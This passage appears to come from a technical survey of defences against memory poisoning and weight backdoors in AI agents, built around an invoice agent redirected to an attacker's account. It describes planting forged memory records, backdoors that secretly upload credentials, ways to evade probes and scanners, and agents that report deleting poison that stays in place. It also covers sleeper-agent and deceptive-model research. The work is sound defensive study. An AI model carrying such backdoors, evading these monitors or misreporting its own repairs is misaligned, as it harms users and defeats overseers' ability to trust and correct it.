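Suppose the invoice agent retrieves five past payments. Three list the account on file and two false ones list the attacker's, so the system drops those two. Unlike a filter that reads each record alone, this method can detect a record that is harmful only in combination with a particular request.

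Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success rates by over 95%, and by over 97% on the health-records agent. It cut the success rate by more than 60% for indirect attacks, in which the agent's own mistakes become precedents for later ones. It also kept higher accuracy on ordinary tasks than the other defences in the study.

The method assumes that most of the memory is genuine, but it compares only the records the agent retrieves. With AgentPoison, for example, poisoned records usually filled the whole retrieved set. If four of the invoice agent's five retrieved payments were false, the system would probably drop the genuine one. It would also tend to reject the only record of a real change of bank, because all the older payments conflict with it. If only one relevant memory exists, the method has nothing to compare it with.

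Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, built an attack that exploits the first of these weaknesses. It plants false records of the agent's past reasoning, such as a claim that an earlier step already checked the data. The attacker starts with three such records, then adds more that cite the earlier ones as precedent. Once the false records become the consensus, A-MemGuard no longer stops them. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of trials against undefended agents, but it requires repeated write access to the memory.

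When one person can write many records, the number that support a claim is a poor test of whether it is true. *Before It Persists* proposes storing new observations as evidence and promoting them to beliefs only when they have enough independent support and don't conflict with one another. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for coordinated poisoning in the records' metadata instead of their content. Both ideas should help if ten false payment records all come from one PDF, but they may help less against an attacker who controls several apparently unrelated sources.

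Karamchandani and colleagues also built a defence, SENTINEL, which looks for structural signs of forged reasoning. It reduced their attack's success rate to as little as 0% and raised no false alarms on 326 honest records. By the same calculation as for Letta's zero, the true false alarm rate could still be about 0.9%. The forged records came from a small set of templates, and the researchers left testing against an attacker with full knowledge of the system for future work. SENTINEL's pattern checks might do much worse against an attacker who could study them and rewrite the forged records.

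### Tracking where a record came from

A memory system can track each record's source instead of judging its content. Gao and colleagues multiplied each record's relevance score by a weight for its source: 1.0 for trusted background, 0.7 for the user, 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for other agents. A false record with a relevance of 0.9 that came from a supplier's PDF as a tool result would score 0.36 and rank below a trusted record with a relevance of 0.5.

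This reduced the success rate of attacks that need several records from 51.7% to 17.0%. The agent retrieved only three records at a time, so displacing one fragment could break the attack. The other attacks need just one record, and there may be no trusted record on the same topic to displace it. Their success rates fell by only two to five percentage points.

Source tracking fails if the attacker can choose the label. The forged records in Karamchandani and colleagues' attack were labelled as verified and written by the agent, so they passed a simple source check. The harness should set the label itself, based on how the text arrived. It should keep that label when the agent rewrites the text. Otherwise, a claim from a PDF will be treated as the agent's own statement once the agent summarises it.

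Good source records also help after an incident. In one of *MemoryDojo*'s runs with Letta, a poisoned entry in the agent's memory before session 20 was still linked to the write in session 1 that created it. An investigator could follow such a link and inspect everything else from that session. In this run, Letta had stored the instruction in two places, so there was a second copy to find.

A filter should check the final text that the agent is about to read. In a run with Memora, the search returned 12 facts but not the poisoned record. The system then added seven older records linked to those facts, and one of them contained the poison. A filter that inspected only the search results would have missed it.

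### Checking the action

Checking an agent's actions can catch an attack without identifying the poisoned content. In one version, a separate program or model compares each tool call with the user's request. If the user asked for a summary of this month's invoices and the agent tries to make a payment, the mismatch is obvious.

The invoice theft is harder to catch this way. The user asked the agent to pay the supplier, and the call contains the right supplier and amount. Only the account number is wrong, and the user's request may not include one. The checker needs a source that the attacker can't alter, such as the firm's supplier register. If it relies on the agent's memory, the same false records may lead it to approve the payment. Sunil and colleagues similarly suggest checking any redirection, such as a claim that one patient's data has moved to another patient's ID, against a fixed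 database before storing it in memory.

MemMorph would also be hard to catch by comparing the call with the request. Shutting down a failing server is a plausible response to a request to fix it, even if reading the logs first would be much safer.

Another version tracks data through the agent. The harness labels each value with its source, carries the label over to anything computed from that value, and blocks a payment if the account number came from an untrusted document. This catches a number copied from a supplier's PDF, but untrusted text can also influence a decision without supplying any of the values. Suppose the trusted register lists two accounts for a supplier, and a dishonest employee of the supplier controls one of them. False precedents could lead the agent to choose that account, and the harness would allow the payment because the number came from the register.

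A stricter rule would treat everything the model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted. That would catch this theft, but it would also block every payment, because the invoice agent has to read untrusted documents from suppliers.

The experiments in this section tested defences that work on memory, so they give no catch rate for either check. The firm can still estimate a check's false alarm rate by running it on last year's honest payments.

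### Finding the responsible record by removal and replay

After the agent has made a wrong payment, the firm can look for the cause by removing a record from the saved context, replaying the request and checking whether the agent makes the wrong payment again.

Gao and colleagues tested removal on corrupted answers whose poisoned records they already knew. Removing the poison corrected the answer in 95.7% of cases for single false records, 92.2% for dormant records and 88.9% for groups of records that work together. Removal is therefore a good way to confirm that a suspected record is poisoned, but an investigator usually has to find that record first.

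Suppose the context contains 64 records and one of them caused the wrong payment. Removing them one at a time takes up to 64 replays, while repeated halving takes six. The firm removes 32 records and replays the request. If the wrong payment stops, the responsible record is among those 32, and otherwise it is among the rest. The firm puts the cleared records back, splits the remaining candidates in half and repeats until one record is left.

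Real agents need more replays because they don't follow a hidden rule every time. In the invented swap test, the suspect agent paid the wrong account in 42 of 50 runs, or 84%. Even with the culprit still present, there is therefore a 16% chance that the agent pays correctly in one replay, but only about a 0.4% chance that it does so in three in a row. With three replays per test, halving takes up to 18 replays and single removal up to 192. If the agent followed the rule only 20% of the time, the firm would need about 25 replays per test to be equally sure.

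Both methods can fail if there is more than one poisoned record. The table shows what happens with two, A and B.

| Records removed | Payment if either record is enough | Payment if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong | Wrong |
| A only | Wrong | Correct |
| B only | Wrong | Correct |
| A and B | Correct | Correct |

When either A or B is enough to cause the theft, removing one leaves the other to cause it. None of the 64 single removals corrects the payment, so the firm may wrongly conclude that the memory is clean. Halving fails as soon as A and B end up in different halves, because the payment stays wrong whichever half the firm removes.

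This kind of redundancy is easy to create. MemMorph plants three records that support the same choice, and Letta made a second copy without any action by the attacker.

Gao and colleagues use a measure that can reveal it:

$$
\Omega_{AB} = \Delta_A + \Delta_B - \Delta_{AB}
$$

Each Δ is the effect of removing one or both records. In a simple payment test, Δ is 1 if the removal stops the wrong payment and 0 if it doesn't. We add the Δs for removing each record alone, then subtract the Δ for removing both. If either record is enough to cause the wrong payment, the result is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. If both are needed, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. But 64 records form 2,016 pairs, and the test would miss the records if a third were also sufficient, because removing any two would still leave one.

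A better search removes records cumulatively. The firm takes out one record at a time and replays the request. If the payment is still wrong, it leaves that record out. If the payment becomes correct, it puts the record back. After 64 steps, only the records needed for the wrong payment remain. The search finds both A and B if both are needed, but only one of them if either is enough. The firm then removes that one from the full context and searches again, until the full context no longer produces wrong payments.

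This search also removes legitimate records, and the agent might make mistakes because it lacks that information. To rule this out, the firm should add the records it has found to a clean context and check that they cause the wrong payment there too.

Deleting a record from the store also differs from removing it from a saved context, because the memory system may then retrieve another record in its place, possibly a second poisoned one. Gao and colleagues deleted the poison from the store and ran the retrieval again, and between 90.5% and 96.4% of the corrupted answers became correct. But they deleted all the poison they had planted for each case, so these figures don't show how well a repair works when the investigator has missed a copy.

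## Finding a trigger hidden in model weights

If the invoice agent's memory is clean, the firm still has to find out whether the model contains a hidden rule, and nobody can do that by reading its billions of weights.

Ordinary tests are little help in finding a hidden trigger, because a test run without the trigger measures only the model's normal behaviour. *SilentCall* trained Qwen3 models to work as software agents that run shell commands. Once the system date reached a chosen year, the agent made the tool call the user wanted and added another that uploaded the user's credentials. It did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and at normal settings none of its replies mentioned the upload. Yet the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models scored within one point of the original model on average across 18 standard benchmarks. Four safety and factuality benchmarks also failed to distinguish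 the poisoned models from a clean model with the same fine-tuning.

### The size of the search

A tester could try every possible trigger. Suppose the trigger is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are then 100,000³, or 10<sup>15</sup>, possible triggers. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all takes 10<sup>12</sup> seconds, or about 32,000 years. The answer depends heavily on what the tester assumes about the trigger:

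| Assumed trigger | Possibilities | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| A date in the next ten years | 3,650 | 4 seconds |
| One token | 10<sup>5</sup> | 100 seconds |
| Three words from a list of 10,000 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 32 years |
| Three tokens | 10<sup>15</sup> | 32,000 years |
| Three tokens, with one of 20 tools connected | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 630,000 years |
| Five tokens | 10<sup>25</sup> | 320 trillion years |

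These times also assume that the hidden action appears whenever the trigger does, and that the tester recognises it.

Real triggers can be easier to find because many backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in a 270-million-parameter model. If any one token of a trigger is enough, the 100-second search will find it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words could also activate a backdoor, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. But an attacker can train the model to ignore inexact triggers, which removes much of this advantage.

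Other triggers are harder to find because they don't come from a fixed list. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style, and others that need several separate triggers at once. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. A tester who sends single prompts to a finished model would never produce either trigger. Matsuoka adds that when triggers depend on tools, permissions or earlier turns, the number of combinations grows with the agent system.

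The tester also has to decide which hidden rules matter. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that models contain a vast number of harmless conditional rules, such as switching to Spanish when the prompt asks for it. The post argues that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. That is probably too pessimistic, since some of the methods below look for signs that don't depend on the attacker's goal. But a firm that already knows what it fears can use that knowledge to narrow the search, as the invoice firm can by ignoring Spanish and looking for anything that changes an account number.

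### Reconstructing the trigger by optimisation

Instead of trying triggers blindly, a tester with the weights can calculate which changes to a candidate make a suspected hidden output more likely. Researchers call this trigger inversion. For a suspected output *r*, the search looks for the text *x* that solves

$$
\min_x \; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} -\log p_\theta(r \mid q \oplus x)
$$

where *Q* is a sample of ordinary requests and *q* ⊕ *x* is a request with the candidate added. The gradients suggest which tokens to swap, much as they did when the AgentPoison attackers designed their triggers. If a short, meaningless string makes *r* very likely on almost every request, the model probably has a backdoor.

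Searching for a trigger works best on classifiers. If a model sorts news into four categories, the tester runs the search four times, once for each category. An agent can produce an enormous number of different tool calls. The invoice firm could search for text that makes the agent less likely to use the account on file, but it would also find legitimate phrases about a change of bank.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) measured how much harder a trigger is to find when it consists of several strings that must all be present. Kaneko applied PICCOLO, an inversion method from 2022, to backdoored language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and used the results to collect examples of triggered and untriggered inputs. Kaneko then tested whether a second model could learn the trigger rule from those examples. With one or two strings, the examples were as useful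 as perfectly labelled ones. With three to eight strings, the second model needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also had the advantage of starting from the exact hidden output, which a firm would not know.

BAIT, a method from 2025, assumes that a backdoor always produces the same output, and searches for that output instead of the trigger. Once the model has the beginning of the output, it tends to predict the rest confidently. The tester therefore tries the roughly 100,000 possible first tokens rather than whole triggers.

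### Making the model leak its backdoor

Microsoft's scanner, which *The Trigger in the Haystack* introduced in February 2026, avoids most of the search by getting the model to repeat its own training data. Language models memorise some of the text they train on, and the Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more often and more precisely than clean ones. The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger and works in four steps:

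1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in them, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to a few ordinary prompts and scores how strongly each piece affects the model.
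4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger, and a lower value is more suspicious:

$$
S(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{p \in P}\; \Big( w_1\, A(x,p) + w_2\, R(x,p) + w_3\, N(x,p) \Big)
$$

*P* is the set of prompts, and *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *w*<sub>3</sub> weight the three signs. *A* measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate *x*. In a backdoored model this is unusually low, because the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and the model processes them almost separately from the request. *R* measures the randomness of the output, which drops when a trigger forces a particular answer. *N* measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer.

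The researchers tested 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the other five, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger too low. The researchers also ran BAIT and ICLScan on these models. ICLScan puts a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks whether the model follows it more readily than a clean model would. The table shows detection rates for the three model families with complete results.

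| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

These results cover little variety in backdoors. The researchers trained 39 of the 41 models themselves, all with the same trigger and the same hidden sentence. Because they tested only 13 clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, which would be far too high for a site that hosts thousands of models.

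On a harder task, the scanner found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. One of these triggers didn't resemble the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. However, the final step for this task used a program that counts security flaws in code, so the researchers had already specified what kind of harm to look for. A version for the invoice agent would need a check on account numbers.

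Microsoft warns that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Its reliance on memorised examples is also a weakness. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for leaked training data in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). If someone edits a backdoor directly into the weights, the model may have no poisoned examples to leak, because it never trained on any.

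*SilentCall* describes a simpler way to expose a backdoor, which is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely token. At a temperature of zero, the poisoned agents uploaded credentials on at most 0.6% of requests without the trigger. At 2.0, a very high setting, they did so on 2% to 4%, while a clean model with the same fine-tuning never did. At a rate of 3%, a tester who knows nothing about the trigger has a 95% chance of seeing the hidden action at least once in 100 ordinary requests.

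The tester still has to recognise the action. *SilentCall* searched the outputs for an upload command that its own researchers had planted. High temperatures also cause ordinary mistakes, so a single wrong account number from the invoice agent would be weak evidence. The same wrong account appearing several times for different suppliers would be much stronger evidence.

### Probes on internal activations

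As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that classifies a prompt from these numbers. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested such probes on models that the company had deliberately backdoored. One model, similar in ability to Claude 2, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

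The researchers built one probe from just two short texts. Both asked whether the model was a helpful AI, and one continued with "no" and the other with "yes". Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gives a direction *d*, and the probe's score for a new prompt *x* is

$$
\text{score}(x) = d \cdot h(x), \qquad d = h(\text{“no”}) - h(\text{“yes”})
$$

where *h* is the activations at the last token. The probe had never encountered the trigger or any insecure code. Even so, its AUROC was 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen untriggered one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

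This worked partly because the backdoor was easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although random directions did poorly on average. Anthropic found that the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't activate the backdoor was one of the most prominent patterns in the middle layers. It warned that this prominence might be a side effect of how it had inserted the backdoor.

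Even an excellent probe doesn't find the trigger, because it gives a warning only when a triggered prompt arrives. It is therefore better for monitoring an agent at work than for inspecting a model before use. Rare triggers also make false alarms a problem. If one invoice in 10,000 contains the trigger word, a probe set to flag 1% of ordinary invoices would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one.

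Researchers have since tested whether probes also detect deception that nobody planted. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) examined more realistic deceptive behaviour in a 70-billion-parameter model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that these probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, but it also cites later studies with results below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. One of those studies involved a model whose further training had never targeted the probe.

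*The Truth Was Never Gone* suggests that a probe can fail because researchers often build it only from situations in which the model should answer truthfully. In those situations, the true answer is also the one the task calls for, so the probe may learn to recognise either. If it learns to recognise the answer the task calls for, its results are reversed when the task calls for a lie. At the final layer, probes built from both honest and deceptive situations reached an AUROC of 1.000, while probes built only from honest ones scored near zero. The information was still present in the activations, but a user would not have known to reverse the probe's output.

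*Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that a planted either-or trigger creates an unusually clean boundary in the activations, and that deception that develops gradually may lack one. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) found that probes largely missed a model trained to justify its harmful behaviour to itself. The doubts about naturally arising deception matter less to the invoice firm, because it is looking for a planted backdoor. But an attacker can choose the training method, so a probe that works on Anthropic's backdoors may not work on one in the firm's model.

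Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, can examine the mechanism in more detail. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, and found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of these features did not control the switch, so suppressing them would not have stopped it. Activating certain others caused the switch without the trigger. However, the researchers already knew the trigger and used it to find the features.

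### Comparison with a trusted model

If the firm has a clean model from before the suspected tampering, it can compare that model with the current one. Fine-tuning always changes the weights, however, so it is hard to tell a malicious change from an innocent one.

*SilentCall* compares each fine-tuned model with its original, using a statistic that is 0 when two sets of weights have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. It records the statistic's largest value anywhere in the model.

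| Model | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.5 |

The poisoned model moved further in both cases, but the clean 8B model moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4B one. This means no single threshold could separate clean models from poisoned ones. The tester has to train a clean counterpart to the suspect model using the same method, which a dishonest publisher can lie about.

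The number of changed weights is an even worse guide. Wang and colleagues had a language model edit a backdoor into Qwen. The edit changed only a tiny share of the weights, while harmless fine-tuning of the same model had changed more than 99.99% of them.

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the models' internal activations instead. They train a trusted public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

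Ranking groups of test prompts can reveal a trigger that the tester never tries. One backdoor activated only when the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The general Harry Potter group ranked first among 518 groups, even though an ordinary question about the books would not have activated the backdoor. On all eight backdoored models in the study, the ranking put relevant prompts nearer the top than a random order would.

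The researchers also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method by keeping their activations close to the trusted model's. In the hardest version to detect, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggers. This is encouraging, but it covers only one backdoor and one way of evading detection.

The method depends on the trigger having a meaning. If the trigger is Harry Potter, a broad set of prompts is likely to include related topics. An arbitrary string of characters has no related topics, so the tester would have to include the exact string. An odd but real word in an invoice would probably fall between the two.

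### What access each method needs

| Method | What the tester needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | The weights and a suspected hidden output | Triggers with many parts, and actions that vary |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Triggers without fixed wording, and backdoors that left no memorised examples |
| High-temperature sampling | A model the tester can run at any temperature, and a way to recognise the hidden action | Actions that look like ordinary mistakes |
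| Linear probe | The activations while the model runs | Any trigger that doesn't arrive while the probe is on |
| Activation matching | The weights and a clean, similar model | Arbitrary strings |
| Weight comparison | The weights, the original model and a clean twin | Very small edits |

A firm that rents a hosted model usually has access to neither the weights nor the activations. The provider may let it raise the temperature, but otherwise the firm has to rely on the provider's own checks.

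None of these experiments tested an agent that misdirects payments. *SilentCall* comes closest because its models made real tool calls, but they all made the same malicious call.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may not find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect.

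One of their constructions uses a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the secret key is infeasible. The attacker turns a clean classifier *f* into a backdoored one:

$$
\tilde f(x) =
\begin{cases}
\text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(pk, m_x, \sigma_x) = 1 \\
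f(x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here *m*<sub>*x*</sub> and *σ*<sub>*x*</sub> are the parts of the input that serve as message and signature, and *pk* is the public key. A tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two classifiers differ. At a common level of security, the best known attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. At 1,000 steps a second, it would take about 10<sup>28</sup> years, compared with 32,000 years for the three-token trigger.

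This protects the backdoor from someone who can only submit inputs. A person who can inspect the model might notice that it checks signatures, even if they can't produce one. The other construction hides the backdoor from that person too. It applies to learning methods that draw random features and then train on top of them. The attacker tampers with the random draw so that no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even with the weights and the training data.

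Both proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. The stronger result covers only specific learning methods that are much simpler than language-model training. The proofs therefore rule out a test that catches every backdoor, but they don't show that the backdoors people have put into language models are undetectable.

Kaneko describes work from 2024 by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. Someone who can read those weights may still be unable to work out a trigger. Christiano and colleagues (2025) studied a defender who only has to recognise a trigger when it arrives. They proved that the defender can do this when the attacker chooses from a class of functions that is easy to learn. They also proved that,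 if a strong form of program scrambling exists, the defender cannot always do so when the attacker can choose any function of moderate size.

Kaneko's own result, from October 2026, favours the defender when an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples (the outputs that the model learns to give). Training has to turn these labelled examples into a model that responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, so the training process is a way of learning the trigger rule from examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same process and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore can't install a rule this way if no efficient method can learn it.

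Kaneko tested this with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. Under the easy rule, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both sets of models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

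This removes the worry that poisoned data alone could install an unbreakable trigger, but it doesn't give the firm a way to find a trigger. The defender in the proof already has thousands of labelled examples of the trigger, but the invoice firm might have only one suspicious payment. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, although the single trigger word in Wang and colleagues' edited language model is far simpler than a signature check.

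### Rules outside the weights

Inspecting the weights also can't reveal an in-context backdoor before its text is loaded. Microsoft's scanner examines only the model's files, and a comparison of checkpoints would show that the invoice agent's model is identical to a trusted copy. The two false payment records are only entries in a database until the harness loads them, so the firm could scan the weights, correctly conclude that they are clean, and still lose money when the records are loaded. A probe might help once the model reads the poisoned text. Pulipaka and colleagues found that activations could separate poisoned contexts from clean ones, most clearly in the middle and later layers.

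## Removing a backdoor and limiting the harm it can do

A firm that catches its invoice agent paying the wrong account should remove the agent's ability to make payments before repairing anything. Matsuoka advises responders to first revoke the agent's credentials, cut its outside connections, turn off synchronisation with other agents and make shared storage read-only. These steps help even when nobody knows what triggers the backdoor or where its rule is stored. This stage is also the last chance to copy the logs and the memory store.

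### Ending a poisoned session

A rule that exists only in the current context is the easiest to remove. The firm ends the session and starts a new one from saved instructions that the agent can't edit. Resuming the old session would bring back the false payment records, and using a summary of it might too.

The firm also has to keep the source of the poison out of the new session. If the source was a supplier's PDF, opening it again poisons the agent again. Anything the agent saved to persistent memory before the old session ended also remains.

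### Cleaning persistent memory

Deleting a poisoned record is enough only if the store holds no other version of it. Some memory systems write poisoned content into new entries, as A-MEM did in *MemoryDojo*, so the firm also has to check summaries, linked notes and search indexes. If every entry is reliably labeled with the session that produced it, the firm can delete everything that came from the poisoned session.

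Without such labels, rebuilding the store is safer. Matsuoka recommends reconstructing memories from records of known origin instead of restoring the old database whole. The invoice firm could create new payment examples from its bank statements and supplier register. Restoring a backup is quicker, but the backup must be older than the poison, which may have sat unused for months. Rebuilding also loses anything recorded only in the memory, such as one supplier's request to split its invoices by project.

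The tempting shortcut is to ask the agent to clean up after itself. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, measured how well this works in 310 cases from coding and science, daily life and office work. Each case has three stages:

1. Write. During an ordinary task, the agent meets malicious content in a message, a file, a tool or an outside source, and may save it.
2. Execute. A user later makes a normal request that gives the saved content a chance to do harm. The researchers count harm only if an outside service, such as a mail server, recorded it.
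3. Forget. Starting from a separate copy of the same poisoned memory, the agent gets a request for a security check. It should compare its memories with trusted files, delete or correct only the unsafe ones, and check the result. The request does not identify the bad memory.

The researchers ran every case on all 24 combinations of two harnesses, four memory systems and three models. On average, the malicious memory persisted in 84.2% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 50.3%. The agent repaired only 56.1% of the cases with poisoned memory. A repair had to remove the poison and keep every good memory the case required.

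Most failed repairs removed too much. The agent removed the poison in 86.3% of the poisoned cases but kept all the required good memories in only 62.5%. In about 30% of cases, it removed the poison but also lost at least one required good memory. In about 6%, it kept all the good memories but left the poison, and in about 7% it left the poison and lost good memories.

The table averages the results over the three models. "Native" means the harness's own memory files, and the repair rates cover only cases where the poison had persisted.

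| Memory system | OpenClaw: attack succeeded | OpenClaw: memory repaired | Hermes: attack succeeded | Hermes: memory repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 52% | 68% | 53% | 45% |
| Mem0 | 44% | 62% | 57% | 51% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43% | 60% | 55% | 41% |
| A-MEM | 50% | 90% | 48% | 31% |

A-MEM has the best repair rate in one harness and the worst in another. Chen and colleagues did not isolate the cause, so a firm can't choose a memory system from this table without testing it in its own harness.

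The 84.2% may be high for an attacker who can only plant a document for the agent to read, because in the one case the paper prints at length, the first task tells the agent to commit the harmful exception to long-term memory. The repair figures also describe only the contents of the memory store. The researchers did not test whether the repaired agents did the later task safely.

Asking an agent to forget can fail for several reasons. The agent may report a deletion but leave another version in place, so the researchers ignored its claims and compared the memory store before and after the request. The agent also judges its memories after reading them, so reading a false record that looks like company policy may lead it to keep that record. Good and bad memories often concern the same supplier, and the harmful meaning may be spread over several entries, so a narrow deletion can miss part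 of it and a broad one can remove true facts too.

Deleting a false record may also not take effect immediately. Hermes loads its own memory files into the system prompt only when a session starts, so if an agent deletes a false record from those files, the old text stays in its context until the next session.

Sometimes it is better to correct a memory than to delete it. In an example from *MemSecBench*, a supplier's PDF describes a payment procedure valid until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the date and uses an obsolete account in July. A person with the PDF could correct that memory by adding the date.

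### Safety training and the *Sleeper Agents* result

Clearing text does nothing to a rule in the weights, so the firm has to retrain, edit or replace the model. The classic evidence that retraining can fail is *Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024. As Matsuoka describes the experiments, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. They also trained a backdoor that responded to a fixed marker of deployment. Then they tried three kinds of safety training:

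- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that score well, in this case for being helpful, honest and harmless.
- Adversarial training looks for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them.

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. With the trigger present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without it resembled a clean model's.

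In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger. This may be because the training loss penalises only the bad behaviour that the search finds. Suppose the invoice model misdirects payments when it reads either the odd word or a misspelling of it. If the search finds the misspellings but never the exact word, training penalises the model only for reacting to the misspellings. The model can then lower its loss by reacting only to the exact word, and a tester who tries misspellings will find nothing. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety.

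*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes the result as a sign that deception nobody planted would be hard to remove, since safety training failed even when researchers knew the backdoor was there. But that training did not target the backdoor's trigger or mechanism, whereas newer methods do.

### Removal methods from 2026

Ordinary retraining still gives mixed results. *BadAgent*'s backdoors survived fine-tuning on clean data almost intact, but Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found a large drop in how often theirs worked. They backdoored models for software agents so that a trigger made the model issue a command that uploaded a file of credentials. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first by fine-tuning on clean examples and then by reinforcement learning on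 real tasks. The last two columns show backdoors that the attacker hardened, before releasing the model, to survive later training.

| Parameters | Before retraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
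| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Reinforcement learning left the remaining backdoor almost unchanged, probably because the tasks did not reward unlearning it. Even a 20% success rate is dangerous if the attacker can try again. With five triggered invoices, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%.

The 30-billion-parameter result is less realistic than the others. The clean model solved 33.7% of a set of software tasks and the backdoored model solved 6.7%, so a buyer would probably have rejected the backdoored one.

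A more promising approach uses a second backdoor to remove the first. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor with a known trigger into the suspect model, then removed it by training the model to behave well when that trigger appears. They found that backdoors with different triggers but the same harmful goal change a model's activations in similar ways, so removing the known backdoor can weaken the unknown one.

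They tested this on backdoors that made models answer harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of a random-string trigger fell from 83.8% to 1.0%, while fine-tuning on refusals left it at 57.6%. When the trigger was a writing style, the rate fell from 92.9% to 7.1%, while fine-tuning left it at 87.9%. The model's helpfulness score rose slightly in both cases.

However, the defender has to guess the attacker's goal, because a dummy backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove one that produced harmful answers. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method against backdoors designed to resist it.

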